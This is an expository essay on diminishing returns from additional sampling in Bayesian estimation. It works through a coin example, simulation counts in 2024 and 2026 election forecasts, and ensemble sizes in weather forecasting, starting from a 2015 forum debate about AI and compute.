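# Does more compute keep improving a probability estimate? Diminishing returns in sampling-based Bayesian estimation

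## How sampling estimates a probability, and the dispute over adding compute

Bayesian statistics treats a probability as a degree of belief and uses a formula, Bayes' rule, to revise it as observations come in. In all but the simplest problems, statisticians can't calculate the result exactly, so they estimate it by having a computer produce random samples, or draws, from the possibilities that the observations leave open. The share of draws in which an event happens is an estimate of its probability. A faster computer produces more draws, which improve the estimate, but each additional draw helps less, and the total improvement approaches a limit.

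Both facts came up in 2015 in an argument on LessWrong, a web forum mostly about reasoning and AI, in the comments under Richard Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. The essay had first appeared in the papers of a Stanford symposium as *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). Loosemore wanted to discredit forecasts in which a superintelligent machine, built to make people happy, puts them all on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that a machine that clever would know that its reasoning can go wrong, that its probabilities contain unavoidable errors, and that limited resources force it to stop searches early, at a point that can affect the conclusion.

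The commenters then turned to whether a machine would surpass human intelligence at all. One thought it would, arguing that intelligence comes down to computing speed, memory and skill at compressing and generalising from information, so a machine with enough processors and storage would become something like a superintelligence. The commenter offered beginners an analogy with sampling, where one can always use more compute to draw more samples and bring the estimates a little closer to the real probabilities.

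Somebody objected to the analogy on the grounds that the improvement takes exponentially more time. The commenter answered that computation grows linearly, since a thousand draws take a thousand times as much as one, and that whether the returns diminish depends on how much one cares about precision. Someone replied that computation may be linear in the number of draws, but accuracy is not. Another objection was that the analogy had confused two different samples, the observations of the world (the data) and the computer's draws. More compute adds draws but no data, so it brings the estimate closer only to whatever answer the data already support. The commenter granted that this limit exists. Someone then suggested that an AI could gather more data by acquiring its own sensors, for instance by interpreting the pictures from every badly secured security camera in the world. A sceptic replied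 that crawling the web very fast does not produce a breakthrough in nanomachines.

Nearly everyone in this exchange was right about something, and a page of algebra is enough to sort out who was right about what.

### Bayes' rule and the counting of draws

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. Write θ for the coin's long-run share of heads, which nobody knows. Bayes' rule needs two ingredients. The prior is the probability that one gives to each value of θ before seeing any tosses; a uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability of getting the observed data if θ had a particular value, and here it is proportional to θ⁶⁰(1 − θ)⁴⁰. The rule multiplies the two and rescales:

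posterior of θ = prior of θ × likelihood of θ ÷ overall probability of the data

The result is the posterior, which gives the probability of each possibility given the data. For this coin, it is a bell-shaped curve with a mean of 61/102, or 0.598, and a standard deviation of 0.048. About two thirds of the probability lies within 0.048 of the mean.

The coin problem is one of the few that can be solved by hand. The difficulty usually comes from the divisor, the overall probability of the data, because it is a sum over every possible combination of the unknowns. A program can easily step through a grid of 100 values for one unknown, but with ten unknowns and 100 values for each, the grid has 100¹⁰ points, a 1 followed by twenty zeros. *Approximating the Posterior*, a chapter of the textbook Bayes Rules!, gives this sum as the reason to approximate the posterior by simulation instead.

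The best-known way to simulate is Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. In its simplest version, the program starts at some value of θ and proposes a nearby one. If the posterior is higher there, the program moves. If it is lower, the program moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new height to the current one, and otherwise stays put for that step. The hard-to-compute divisor is the same in both heights, so it cancels. Over a long run, the program spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability, and its position at each step is one draw.

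We then estimate the probability that the coin favours heads by counting the share of draws with θ above 0.5. The exact value for this posterior is 0.977, so about 98 of every 100 draws will be above 0.5. Similarly, the mean of the draws estimates the mean of the posterior. The course notes *Markov Chain Monte Carlo* treat such averages as the main thing people want from the samples. A probability is also an average, taken over a score that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not.

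The commenter who defended the analogy made a good historical point about all this. Stepping through a grid costs exponentially more with every added unknown, while sampling costs the same again for each added draw, and that change did a great deal to bring Bayesian methods back into use. (Sampling does not always escape the explosion. In some problems with many unknowns, the number of draws needed itself grows exponentially.)

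### What each further digit costs

How far off is an estimate made by counting? Let p be the exact posterior probability of the event and N the number of independent draws. Each draw scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of one score, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent quantities add up, so the total of N scores has variance Np(1 − p). Dividing the total by N turns it into a share, and divides the variance by N². That leaves p(1 − p)/N, and the square root gives the typical size of the error:

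standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N )

Simulation error, also called Monte Carlo error, is the expected gap between an estimate from N draws and the value that infinitely many draws would give. For the probability that the coin favours heads, it is about 0.015 with 100 draws, 0.0015 with 10,000 and 0.00015 with a million.

This is called the square-root law because N is under a square root. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and gaining one more correct decimal digit, which means cutting the error to a tenth, takes a hundred times as many. If a computer makes 10,000 draws a second and the event has a probability of one half, one second of work gives a standard error of 0.005. One more digit takes 100 seconds, two more take nearly three hours, three take eleven and a half days, and four take a little over three years.

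Much of the dispute over "linear" and "exponential" arose because the two sides measured compute against different quantities. Compute grows linearly with the number of draws, quadratically with precision (one divided by the error), and exponentially with the number of correct digits, since each additional digit takes 100 times as many draws. The objector who spoke of exponentially more time was right about digits. But the same objector appealed to computational complexity, a field that usually measures compute against the size of the problem. The formula can't settle that part of the dispute because it contains only N, p and the error, not the number of unknowns.

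The argument that diminishing returns depend only on what one cares about is weaker, because each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes about a hundred times as many samples, whatever the estimate is for. Preferences determine when to stop sampling.

More draws reduce the error on average, but not always, because a particular batch of extra draws can push an estimate the wrong way. When N is large, the normal distribution implies that doubling the number of draws brings the estimate closer to its limit about 65% of the time and moves it further away the rest of the time.

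The formula assumes independent draws, but in MCMC each step begins where the last one ended, so neighbouring draws resemble one another and a long run may contain less information than its length suggests. Statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give the same simulation error. *Practice questions (Quiz 2)*, from a statistics course at the University of British Columbia, reproduces the output of a small model fitted with Stan, a widely used sampling program. The run kept 1,000 draws after discarding 1,000 as warm-up, but the effective sample size for the logarithm of the posterior density was only 331. The posterior standard deviation of that quantity was 1.04, and dividing it by the square root of 331 gives 0.057, which rounds to the simulation error of 0.06 in the output.

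The same output also gives the model's prediction for a new observation, which has a posterior mean of 0.64 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.27. The simulation error in that mean is about 0.01. The effective sample size is 1,023, slightly more than the number of draws, which can happen when successive draws tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean. The student's run took only a second or two, yet its simulation error was already about thirty times smaller than the uncertainty in the prediction. Running the model all night would have reduced the simulation error but not that uncertainty.

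### Draws are not data

The coin example illustrates the same point. The posterior standard deviation of 0.048 measures the uncertainty about θ that remains after 100 tosses. If we estimate the posterior mean from 10,000 independent draws, the simulation error is 0.048 divided by 100, or about 0.0005. With a million draws, it falls to about 0.00005. More draws bring the estimate closer to 0.598, but the posterior standard deviation stays at 0.048 because nobody has tossed the coin again. Even if the coin is fair and the 60 heads were luck, the estimate still approaches 0.598 rather than 0.5.

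So the analogy went wrong with the commenter's phrase "the real probabilities". When pressed, the commenter said the limit was usually the true probability that someone with full information would hold. Extra draws instead converge to the posterior given the data in hand, which for this coin may easily be 0.05 or 0.1 away from the truth.

One can be exact about how little the extra draws are worth. Write m for the posterior mean, v for the posterior variance (the square of the standard deviation) and m̂ for the average of N independent draws. The distance from the estimate to the truth has two parts:

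m̂ − θ = (m̂ − m) + (m − θ)

The first part is simulation error, and its expected square is v/N. The second is the error that would remain if the computer had delivered the posterior mean perfectly. If the model is right, the true θ behaves, given the data, like one more draw from the posterior, so the expected square of this part is v. The random numbers inside the computer have nothing to do with the coin, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their expected squares simply add:

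expected squared error = v + v/N = v(1 + 1/N)

With a single draw, the expected squared error is twice the best attainable. Ten draws bring it within 10% of the best and 100 draws within 1%. For the coin, the figures are these:

| Independent draws | Simulation error | Typical distance from the truth | Squared error above the best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.068 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.051 | 10% |
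| 100 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.048 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.048 | 0.0001% |

One more toss of the coin multiplies the expected posterior variance by 102/103, a reduction of just under 1%. Going from 100 draws to infinitely many also lowers the expected squared error by just under 1%, so unlimited compute would improve the estimate about as much as one more toss.

That comparison makes small samples look slightly better than they are. The (1 + 1/N) result concerns the average squared error of an average, and some questions require more draws. If an event has a posterior probability of one in a thousand, a batch of 100 draws will miss it about nine times out of ten, and the estimate will be zero. The squared error is tiny, but an estimate of zero would be unacceptable to someone deciding whether to build a flood wall. Anybody who needs the tails of a distribution,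 or a small difference between two options, has good reason to run many thousands of draws. Those draws describe the shape of the posterior more accurately, but the posterior still contains only what the data and the model put there.

The suggestion that an AI could collect its own data does answer the objection that draws are not data. If compute can be turned into observations, then more compute can reduce the coin's posterior standard deviation of 0.048. But the square-root law also applies to observations. Halving the standard deviation takes a total of about 400 tosses, and halving it again takes about 1,600. Whether that sort of return can support an argument about unlimited capability is a separate question, which depends on much more than the coin example.

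### Errors that more draws leave in place

More draws reduce only simulation error. The floor is the error that remains when the number of draws goes to infinity and nothing else changes, and it can have three causes.

The coin example has already shown one of them, too little data. Another is approximation error, which comes from replacing the exact posterior with something else, usually because the exact one is slow to compute. For example, an analyst might save time by replacing the coin's posterior with a normal curve of the same mean and standard deviation. Under that curve, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.979, compared with 0.977 under the exact posterior. With 100 draws, the simulation error hides this difference. With a million, the simulation error is about a tenth of the gap, so the extra computing gives a very precise estimate of 0.979 instead of the exact posterior's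 0.977.

Model error is worse, because more data may not fix it either. It is the error that remains when the posterior is computed exactly but the assumed model of the world is false. Suppose the person recording the tosses writes down one tail in ten as a head. A coin that lands heads 55.6% of the time will then be recorded as landing heads 60% of the time. A model that assumes the record is accurate will settle on 0.60, and more tosses will only narrow the posterior around that figure. If the analyst suspects the recorder but does not know the rate of mistakes, they cannot tell a biased coin from a careless recorder using the tosses alone. UBC's *STAT 520*, a set of lecture notes on Bayesian analysis, lists this among the ways a Bayesian method can fail to reach the truth even with unlimited data. The notes also give a more extreme case, in which the prior assigns zero probability to some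 possibility. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood and gets zero again, however many observations arrive. Statisticians call the advice against assigning such zeros Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

Nobody knows the true probability of a real event, so nobody can measure how far a forecast is from it. The usual measure, the Brier score, instead compares the forecast with what happened. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

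The (1 + 1/N) result also applies to the Brier score. If an event has probability p given the forecaster's data, and the forecaster estimates p from N simulated outcomes, the expected score is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/N). For events with a probability of 70%, the best attainable expected score is 0.21, and a forecaster with only 100 draws can expect 0.2121.

The other errors are large by comparison. If a faulty model puts the same 70% events at 80%, the expected score rises by the square of the 10-point mistake, which is 0.01. Simulation error adds 0.16/N, so beyond 16 draws it is smaller than the model's error. Better data can lower the expected score. If new information shows the forecaster that half of the 70% events really have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, the best attainable score drops from 0.21 to 0.17. That improvement is about twenty times as large as the one from raising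 100 draws to infinity.

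## The 2024 US election forecast: 80,000 simulations

Many election forecasters publish the number of draws behind their estimates. On 5 November 2024, election day, the statistician Nate Silver published his final forecast of the race between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, based on 80,000 simulated elections. Harris won 50.015% of them. Silver normally runs 40,000, according to *Nate Silver's final forecast* (Liu, 2024). Doubling the number did not settle who was ahead in his model, and another well-known model's estimate differed from his by six percentage points.

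### From polls to simulated elections

A US presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win, and almost every state gives all its votes to the candidate who comes first there. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely different combinations of results are across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and there are far too many to work through by hand.

FiftyPlusOne, a polling site, described the procedure when it launched its model for the 2026 congressional elections. The model averages the polls in each race, giving recent ones more weight and correcting for pollsters whose results usually lean towards one party. It combines that average with other predictors, such as past results and fundraising, to get an expected margin. It then takes the errors the same method would have made in earlier elections and separates them into parts shared by all races, by races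 in the same region and by races in the same state, plus a part specific to each race.

To simulate one election, the program draws a random error of each kind, adds these errors to the expected margins and records who wins. A national error of 3 points towards the Republicans moves every race 3 points that way. A presidential model does the same with states and adds up the electoral votes. Each simulated election is one draw, and the forecast is the share of draws that a candidate wins.

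### A lead of 12 simulations

The newspaper Dawn quoted Silver's exact counts. Harris won 40,012 simulations and Trump won 39,718. The other 270 were ties at 269 electoral votes, which Silver counted against Harris because the House of Representatives would probably have chosen Trump. Harris therefore won 12 more than half of the simulations.

The standard error of a share near one half is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 80,000) = 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points

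With the usual 40,000 simulations, it would have been 0.25 points. Harris's lead over 50% was 0.015 points, less than a tenth of the standard error. If Silver had repeated the whole run with new random numbers, the chance of Harris leading again would have been only about 52%. Suppose that 50.015% really was the model's limiting value. For the lead to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, we need

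2 × 0.5 / √N = 0.00015, so N ≈ 44 million

That is more than 550 times as many simulations as Silver ran. The Independent quoted Silver as saying the race was "literally closer than a coin flip", a reference to evidence that real coins land heads 50.5% of the time. The usual 40,000 simulations would be just about enough to detect a bias of that size.

If Silver had split ties evenly between the candidates, Harris would have had 50.18%. His judgement about how the House of Representatives would decide a tie therefore changed the forecast by about as much as the simulation error, and by eleven times the lead.

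### Six points between models

Other forecasters had much the same polls. *538's final forecasts for the 2024 election* (Morris, 2024), from the site Silver used to run, gave Harris a 50.33% chance of winning, Trump 49.45% and a tie 0.22%. *US ELECTIONS* (Burrowes, 2024) collected several other final forecasts, including The Economist's, which gave Harris 56% and Trump 43%, and CNalysis's, which gave Harris 69.8% and Trump 29.5%. Split Ticket's *Our Final Forecast* (2024), published the day before, gave Harris 53%.

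| Forecast | Harris's chance | Points above Silver | Multiple of Silver's simulation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 50.0% | | |
| 538 | 50.3% | 0.3 | 2 |
| Split Ticket | 53% | 3 | 17 |
| The Economist | 56% | 6 | 34 |
| CNalysis | 69.8% | 20 | 112 |

The Economist's figure also has simulation error. Its model produced 10,001 draws. *How The Economist's Presidential Forecast Works* (2024) suggests that the number is odd so that the median is always one of the simulated elections and can't be 269.5 electoral votes. If those draws were independent, the standard error was 0.5 points. The gap between The Economist's and Silver's forecasts is still about 11 times their combined standard error.

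One possible source of the six points is the correlation between polling errors in different states. Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points in each of seven equally important states, and polling errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. The leader then has a 69% chance in each state. If the seven errors are unrelated, the leader has an 86% chance of winning at least four states. If the polls miss by the same amount everywhere, the leader wins all seven or none, so the same polls give only a 69% chance of winning at least four.

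This matters most when one candidate is ahead nearly everywhere. On the morning of the 2016 election, which Hillary Clinton lost, four forecasters put her chances of winning at 72%, 91%, 98% and 99%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on The Economist's model, wrote in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that a 99% forecast can come from underestimating polling errors other than sampling error.

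In 2024 the race was so close that a wider or more correlated error would have left the odds near even. The odds depended instead on the margin each forecaster expected. Morris expected the polls to miss by 3.8 points on average. If such misses follow a normal curve, adding just 0.7 points to Harris's expected margin in the decisive states raises a 50% chance to 56%. Two careful teams could differ by that much solely because they correct differently for pollsters' lean, which FiftyPlusOne finds is 1 to 4 points towards one party for some pollsters. Morris wrote that small changes to the model's settings could move Harris's chance by a percentage point, which is more than five times Silver's simulation error.

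Earlier in a campaign, forecasters also have to decide how much opinion might still change. In *whats gonna happen between now and november 5* (2024), Gelman named this and systematic polling error as a key difference between forecasts. The July post *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) shows how widely forecasts can differ, with the Economist giving the Republican a 75% chance and a reader pointing out that 538 had the race close to even.

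Draws take little compute, but more of them would not have narrowed these gaps. The web page *2024 ELECTION MONTE CARLO SIMULATIONS* ran a million draws from a betting site's odds for each state. That kept the simulation error to at most 0.05 percentage points, but the result could be no better than the odds and assumptions it used.

Forecasters of the 2026 midterms chose similar numbers of simulations. FiftyPlusOne ran 40,000 and warned that its results could still change by a few decimals from one run to the next. Silver's newsletter, Silver Bulletin, also ran 40,000, using techniques that steady the results and so raise the effective sample size. The Economist ran 25,001 (Segger, 2026, *Our prediction model for America's midterm elections*). RacetotheWH's *The 2026 House Forecast* used 10,000 per update, and Phillips's *The 2026 Senate Forecast* used 50,000 a day.

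The 2026 House forecasts disagreed more than the 2024 forecasts did. The Economist put the Democrats' chance of winning the House at 97.9% in April, Decision Desk HQ (2026) put it at 62% in July, and FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) put it at 85% in August. Some of that spread reflects the different dates, and The Economist assumed district boundaries would not change. Simulation error explains almost none of the spread, since it was below 0.2 percentage points for both The Economist and FiftyPlusOne.

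### The shortage of elections

Only elections can show whether Silver or The Economist had the better figure. Harris's loss slightly favours the lower one, but a candidate with a 56% chance of winning still loses 44 times in 100. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how slowly such evidence builds up. They compared a pundit who tosses a coin with a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections. The forecaster would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the pundit, and a forecaster who is right 55% of the time would need 2,236 years.

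We can apply the same test to the six-point gap. Suppose the true chance were 56% in every election. A forecaster who always said 56% would need about 740 elections, or nearly 3,000 years, to have a 95% chance of getting a better Brier score than one who always said 50%.

It might seem that the states multiply the evidence by 51. Grimmer and colleagues show why they don't. Let T be the number of elections, K the number of states, σ² the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and ρ the correlation between states in whether the forecast is right. Then

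variance of measured accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ) / (K × T) + σ²ρ / T

Adding states shrinks only the first term. If ρ is 0.5, the 51 contests in one election carry about as much information as two independent ones, and so would 10,000 counties with the same correlation. Grimmer and colleagues also ran simulations in which 538's 2020 model was exactly true. Even then, it took 84 years to distinguish that model reliably from The Economist's on state-level Brier scores, and more than 4,000 years on the average error in electoral votes.

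Gelman thought they had overstated the case by scoring only wins and losses. Forecasts also predict margins, and a coin toss for the 1984 landslide would have looked ridiculous immediately. This is a good objection to the comparison with a coin, but Gelman agreed that scoring margins doesn't make it practical to compare serious forecasts. If Silver and The Economist differed only by those 0.7 points of expected margin, scoring them on margins would cut the wait from about 740 elections to about 470.

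The shortage of elections also affects how people build the models. FiftyPlusOne estimates the size and correlation of its errors from roughly 100,000 past misses. Because those misses come from only about ten elections, the site gives extreme errors a higher probability in its model. With so few elections to learn from, forecasters can defend quite different assumptions about polling error.

### What the precision is worth

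In the 2015 exchange, the defender of the sampling analogy said that whether returns diminish depends on how much one cares about precision. A bet is a fair test of this. Burrowes reported that prediction markets had Trump above 60% that day, so suppose that a contract paying $1 if Harris won cost 40 cents. Someone who trusted Silver's model would expect to make 10 cents per contract. To reverse the decision to buy, simulation error would have to move the estimate 10 points, which is 57 standard errors with 80,000 simulations. With just 100 simulations, the bettor would pick the wrong side about 2% of the time, and with 1,000 practically never, so the other 79,000 were worth nothing to this bettor.

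A different model could easily reverse the bet. ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race* describes an academic model that, 100 days before the election, gave Harris a 25% chance of winning. Anyone who still believed that figure would have bet on Trump.

If the price had been exactly 50 cents, the bettor would have needed those 44 million simulations to be reasonably sure which side to take, but the right side would have been worth only 0.015 cents per contract, or $150 on a million contracts. Each time the gap between price and probability halves, the bettor needs four times as many simulations to choose a side, and the right choice is worth half as much.

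The commenter was right that preferences determine what a given reduction in error is worth. A client who pays only for an answer that clears two standard errors, for example, would get no value from the first 40 million simulations and all of it from the last few. For the ordinary bettor, though, returns fall off even faster than the square-root law implies, because precision beyond what the bettor needs to decide has no value.

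Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) worked out in *One and Done?* when it is better to stop after very few draws. In their example, someone must choose between two options, only one of which is correct, and picks the one that most of the draws favour. If the probability that the first option is correct is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a random guesser is right 50% of the time and someone who knows the exact probability is right 75% of the time. Someone who takes one draw is right 67% of the time, and three draws raise this to 70%.

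Draws also take time that could go into the next decision. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one earns, Vul and colleagues found that one draw is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing. If mistakes are free and a draw takes as long as the action, it is best to take no draws. At $1 per correct answer, a person who makes 100 random guesses in 100 seconds earns $50 on average, while taking one draw before each choice leaves time for only 50 choices, which can earn at most $50.

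When one option is almost certain to be correct, the first draw helps a lot and later ones add little. Taking many draws instead of one helps most when the more likely option has a probability of around 70%. Near 50%, no number of draws helps much, because even someone who knew the exact probability would be wrong about half the time. Silver's forecast was close to 50%, so it was little better than a coin toss for picking the winner.

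The case for very few draws is strongest for small decisions that people make often. People seem to take more care when more is at stake. Across 25 earlier experiments, Vul and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the stakes and the number of samples that people's choices implied. Forecasters also have reason to make long runs because they use the same simulations to estimate rare outcomes. Silver's simulations produced 270 ties, a 0.34% chance with a standard error of 0.02 points, whereas a run of 1,000 would be expected to produce only three or four ties and might produce none. 538 put the chance at 0.22%, nearly six of Silver's standard errors lower, so even here the models differed by more than the simulation error.

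## Weather ensembles: from 50 forecasts to 7,424

Weather forecasters can measure how extra draws affect the accuracy of their probabilities because they get new results every few hours from thousands of places, while election forecasters get one presidential result every four years.

A weather model starts from the present state of the atmosphere and computes how it will develop. Nobody knows that state exactly, and small differences at the start grow into different weather within days. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the observations. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 15 of 50 members have rain in Paris on Thursday, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain.

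Each ensemble member is a draw that takes a lot of computing, because it simulates the whole atmosphere for up to two weeks. Silver ran 80,000 simulated elections, but the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run 50-member ensembles since December 1996 (Leutbecher, 2017, *Ensemble size*). With 50 independent members, a 30% chance of rain has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, about 36 times Silver's. A 1997 analysis nevertheless concluded that nobody needed more than 30 members.

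### What another 50 members are worth

The Brier score grades the forecast of a single yes-or-no event, but a temperature forecast is a whole distribution. Meteorologists often grade it with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For any temperature u, the ensemble implies a probability that the real temperature will be u or lower. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of these probabilities over every threshold u:

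CRPS = ∫ [F(u) − H(u)]² du

F(u) is the share of members at or below u. H(u) is 1 if the observed temperature was at or below u, and 0 otherwise. If one member forecasts 20°C, another forecasts 24°C, and the observed temperature is 21°C, then F is 0.5 between 20 and 24 degrees, while H changes from 0 to 1 at 21. The squared difference between F and H is therefore 0.25 across all 4 degrees, which gives a CRPS of 1 degree. Lower scores are better. With only one member, the CRPS is the absolute difference between its forecast and the observed temperature.

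The effect of ensemble size on this score follows a short formula. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, proved that

expected CRPS with M members = expected CRPS with infinitely many + d / 2M

where d is the average difference between two members. The proof requires only that the members be interchangeable, so that relabelling them would change nothing.

With infinitely many members, the score equals the average distance between a member and the real weather, minus d/2. In a reliable ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, so this average distance is d and the floor is d/2. The expected score of such an ensemble with M members is the floor times (1 + 1/M), the same factor as for squared error in the coin example.

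An ensemble of 50 members therefore scores 2% worse than an infinitely large one, and an ensemble of 100 scores 1% worse. Going from 50 members to 100 improves the score by about 1%, while cutting from 50 to 20 makes it about 3% worse.

Leutbecher tested this on a real forecasting system by running ECMWF's model at reduced resolution with 200 members for each of the 92 days of summer 2016. The test covered winds, temperatures and pressure patterns above the surface, outside the tropics, up to 15 days ahead. On average, 50 members scored 2% worse than the estimated limit and 200 members 0.5% worse, as the formula predicts. Leutbecher wrote in a summary of the research, *How many ensemble members are desirable?*, that the law holds "reasonably well" even when the ensemble is not perfectly reliable.

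The d/2M term must appear if the members are interchangeable, so the agreement is less surprising than it looks. The experiment mainly tested whether the floor was close to d/2, that is, whether the ensemble was nearly reliable. Upper-air winds and temperatures are probably an easy case, because rain and surface temperature depend more on local detail that a model can get wrong.

Model error doesn't change the penalty for having few members because, as Ferro and colleagues point out, that penalty depends only on the differences between members, not on the observations. Suppose two members differ by 2 degrees on average. A reliable ensemble then has a floor of 1 degree, and having only 50 members adds 0.02 degrees. If model error raises the floor to 1.5 degrees, the penalty is still 0.02 degrees, so unlimited members would remove only that and leave the half degree of model error.

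Researchers can also use the formula to save compute. By subtracting the penalty for a small ensemble, they can estimate the score of an infinite ensemble from a few members. Leutbecher found that corrected scores from 2 to 8 members could predict how a change to the model would affect the 50-member forecast. A scientist comparing two versions of a model may therefore need fewer than ten members, even though the public gets a better forecast from more than 50.

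### Averages settle early and extremes late

Leutbecher nevertheless concluded that 50 members were too few for operational forecasts. Doubling the computation would improve the CRPS by only 1%, but the CRPS averages over the whole distribution, and some users need only its tail. In simulations with a normal distribution, Leutbecher scored estimates of the 98th percentile, the value that only 2% of outcomes exceed. Estimates from 50 members scored 7% worse than those from infinitely many, and estimates from 200 members scored 2% worse.

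Suppose a farmer can protect a crop for 1% of what a frost would destroy. Protection pays whenever the chance of frost is above 1%. If the true chance is 2%, an ensemble of 50 will contain no frost about 36% of the time, and a farmer who trusts it will leave the crop uncovered. The bettor in the election example has the same problem, but a simulation error that hardly affects a decision with a 40% threshold can easily reverse one with a 1% threshold.

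Craig and colleagues used a weather model fine enough to simulate individual storms to study how quickly different quantities converge in a 1,000-member ensemble. LMU Munich's *How large does an ensemble need to be?* (2022) summarises the results. The error in the mean followed the square-root law even with fewer than 10 members. The standard deviation needed up to 100 members before its error did the same. The 95th percentile showed no clear sign of converging even at 1,000.

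Part of the explanation is that few members land near an extreme percentile. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, give the standard approximation for large n:

standard error of a percentile ≈ √( α(1 − α) / n ) ÷ f

Here α is the percentile as a fraction, n is the number of members, and f is the height of the probability curve at that percentile. The curve is low in the tail, and dividing by a small f makes the error large. For a normal distribution, it takes about 220 members to estimate the 95th percentile as precisely as 50 members estimate the mean, and about 4,400 to estimate the 99.9th percentile that precisely.

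The normal curve can't fully explain the result, because by that calculation 1,000 members should be plenty for the 95th percentile. Craig and colleagues found that many weather variables are far from normally distributed. Precipitation is highly skewed, with many dry or drizzly members and a few downpours, and its probability density can be very low at the 95th percentile. Combining neighbouring locations improved the estimates for convective rain, whose exact position is largely random, but not for smoother variables. Neighbouring points in a smooth temperature field have nearly identical values, so they add little to the effective sample size.

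### 7,424 forecasts a day

Physics-based models use equations to calculate the motion of air, heat and moisture in small time steps on a global grid. A learned emulator replaces that calculation with a neural network. Developers train the network on past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast. Training takes a lot of computation, but each forecast afterwards takes only about a minute.

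In *Huge ensembles*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025) used this to make 7,424 forecasts from each day of June, July and August 2023. They trained 29 versions of the network separately, to represent uncertainty about the model, and started each version from 256 slightly different states. The forecasts for one starting day took 45 minutes on 256 graphics processors, or about a minute and a half of processor time per forecast. The whole project used 18,432 processor-hours. Keeping just 12 variables filled two petabytes, so storage became a bottleneck.

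They chose the ensemble's size based on how far into the tail they wanted to reach. For a normal distribution, about 7,000 members are enough to expect one four standard deviations from the mean. Reaching five would take about a million. The 2015 objector's "exponentially more time" if anything understates the growth, because each additional standard deviation multiplies the number of members needed by a larger factor than the last.

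The team compared the full 7,424-member ensemble with a 58-member ensemble from the same emulator, using forecasts made ten days before a hot spell near Shreveport, Louisiana. In the smaller ensemble, 10 members forecast extreme heat, a probability of 17% with a 95% confidence interval from 8.6% to 28%. In the full ensemble, 1,340 members did, a probability of 18% with an interval from 17.1% to 18.9%. Using 128 times as many members made the interval about 11 times narrower, as expected from the square-root law, but hardly changed the estimated probability.

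Over the whole summer, the CRPS improved by less than about 5%. The (1 + 1/M) law predicts 1.7% for a reliable ensemble. A version of the score that counts only temperatures above a high threshold also improved by less than about 5%. Leutbecher showed that in a reliable ensemble the same factor applies to this version too, however the thresholds are weighted.

A third score, the outcome-weighted CRPS, improved much more. It is calculated only for occasions when extreme heat occurred, using only the members that forecast extreme heat. In effect, it measures how well the ensemble describes the size of an extreme, given that one occurred. Mahesh and colleagues report a gain of roughly 20%, and *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) reports 17%.

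The larger gain is expected, because most of the ensemble is discarded. At Shreveport, the small ensemble had only ten members left to describe the extreme. Under the (1 + 1/M) law, an ensemble of about five members would gain 17% from adding infinitely many more. If about a tenth of the 58 members typically passed the threshold, the law accounts for the whole improvement.

The outcome-weighted score also has a known defect. It ignores days when no extreme occurred, so a forecaster can improve it by exaggerating the danger every day. Mahesh and colleagues argue that their ensemble did not do this, because exaggeration would have worsened the other scores, which held steady. That defence is fair, but someone deciding whether to prepare for a heatwave doesn't yet know whether it will come, and the scores that cover that situation improved by a few percent at most.

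### Heat that no member reached

Risser and colleagues compared the hottest temperature of summer 2023 at each place on land with the hottest in forecasts made ten days ahead. On 5.8% of the land area, the real maximum was above that of every member of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. With the 7,424-member ensemble, this happened on 0.6% of the land area.

Even a perfect ensemble of M members misses some outcomes. If the real weather behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 values, so it is hotter than every member with probability 1/(M + 1). Including outcomes colder than every member would double that probability, but Risser and colleagues counted only the hotter ones.

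| Ensemble | Misses of a perfect ensemble of that size | Actual misses | Size of a perfect ensemble with as many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics model, 50 members | 2.0% | 5.8% | 16 |
| Emulator, 7,424 members | 0.01% | 0.6% | 166 |

Misses fell by 5.2 percentage points, and the formula accounts for only about two of those points. The comparison changes the model as well as the number of members, but a better model probably doesn't explain the other three. When Risser and colleagues compared the two models with nearly equal numbers of members, the physics model's hottest member was warmer than the emulator's over about two thirds of the area. Switching to the emulator with the same number of members would probably have increased the misses.

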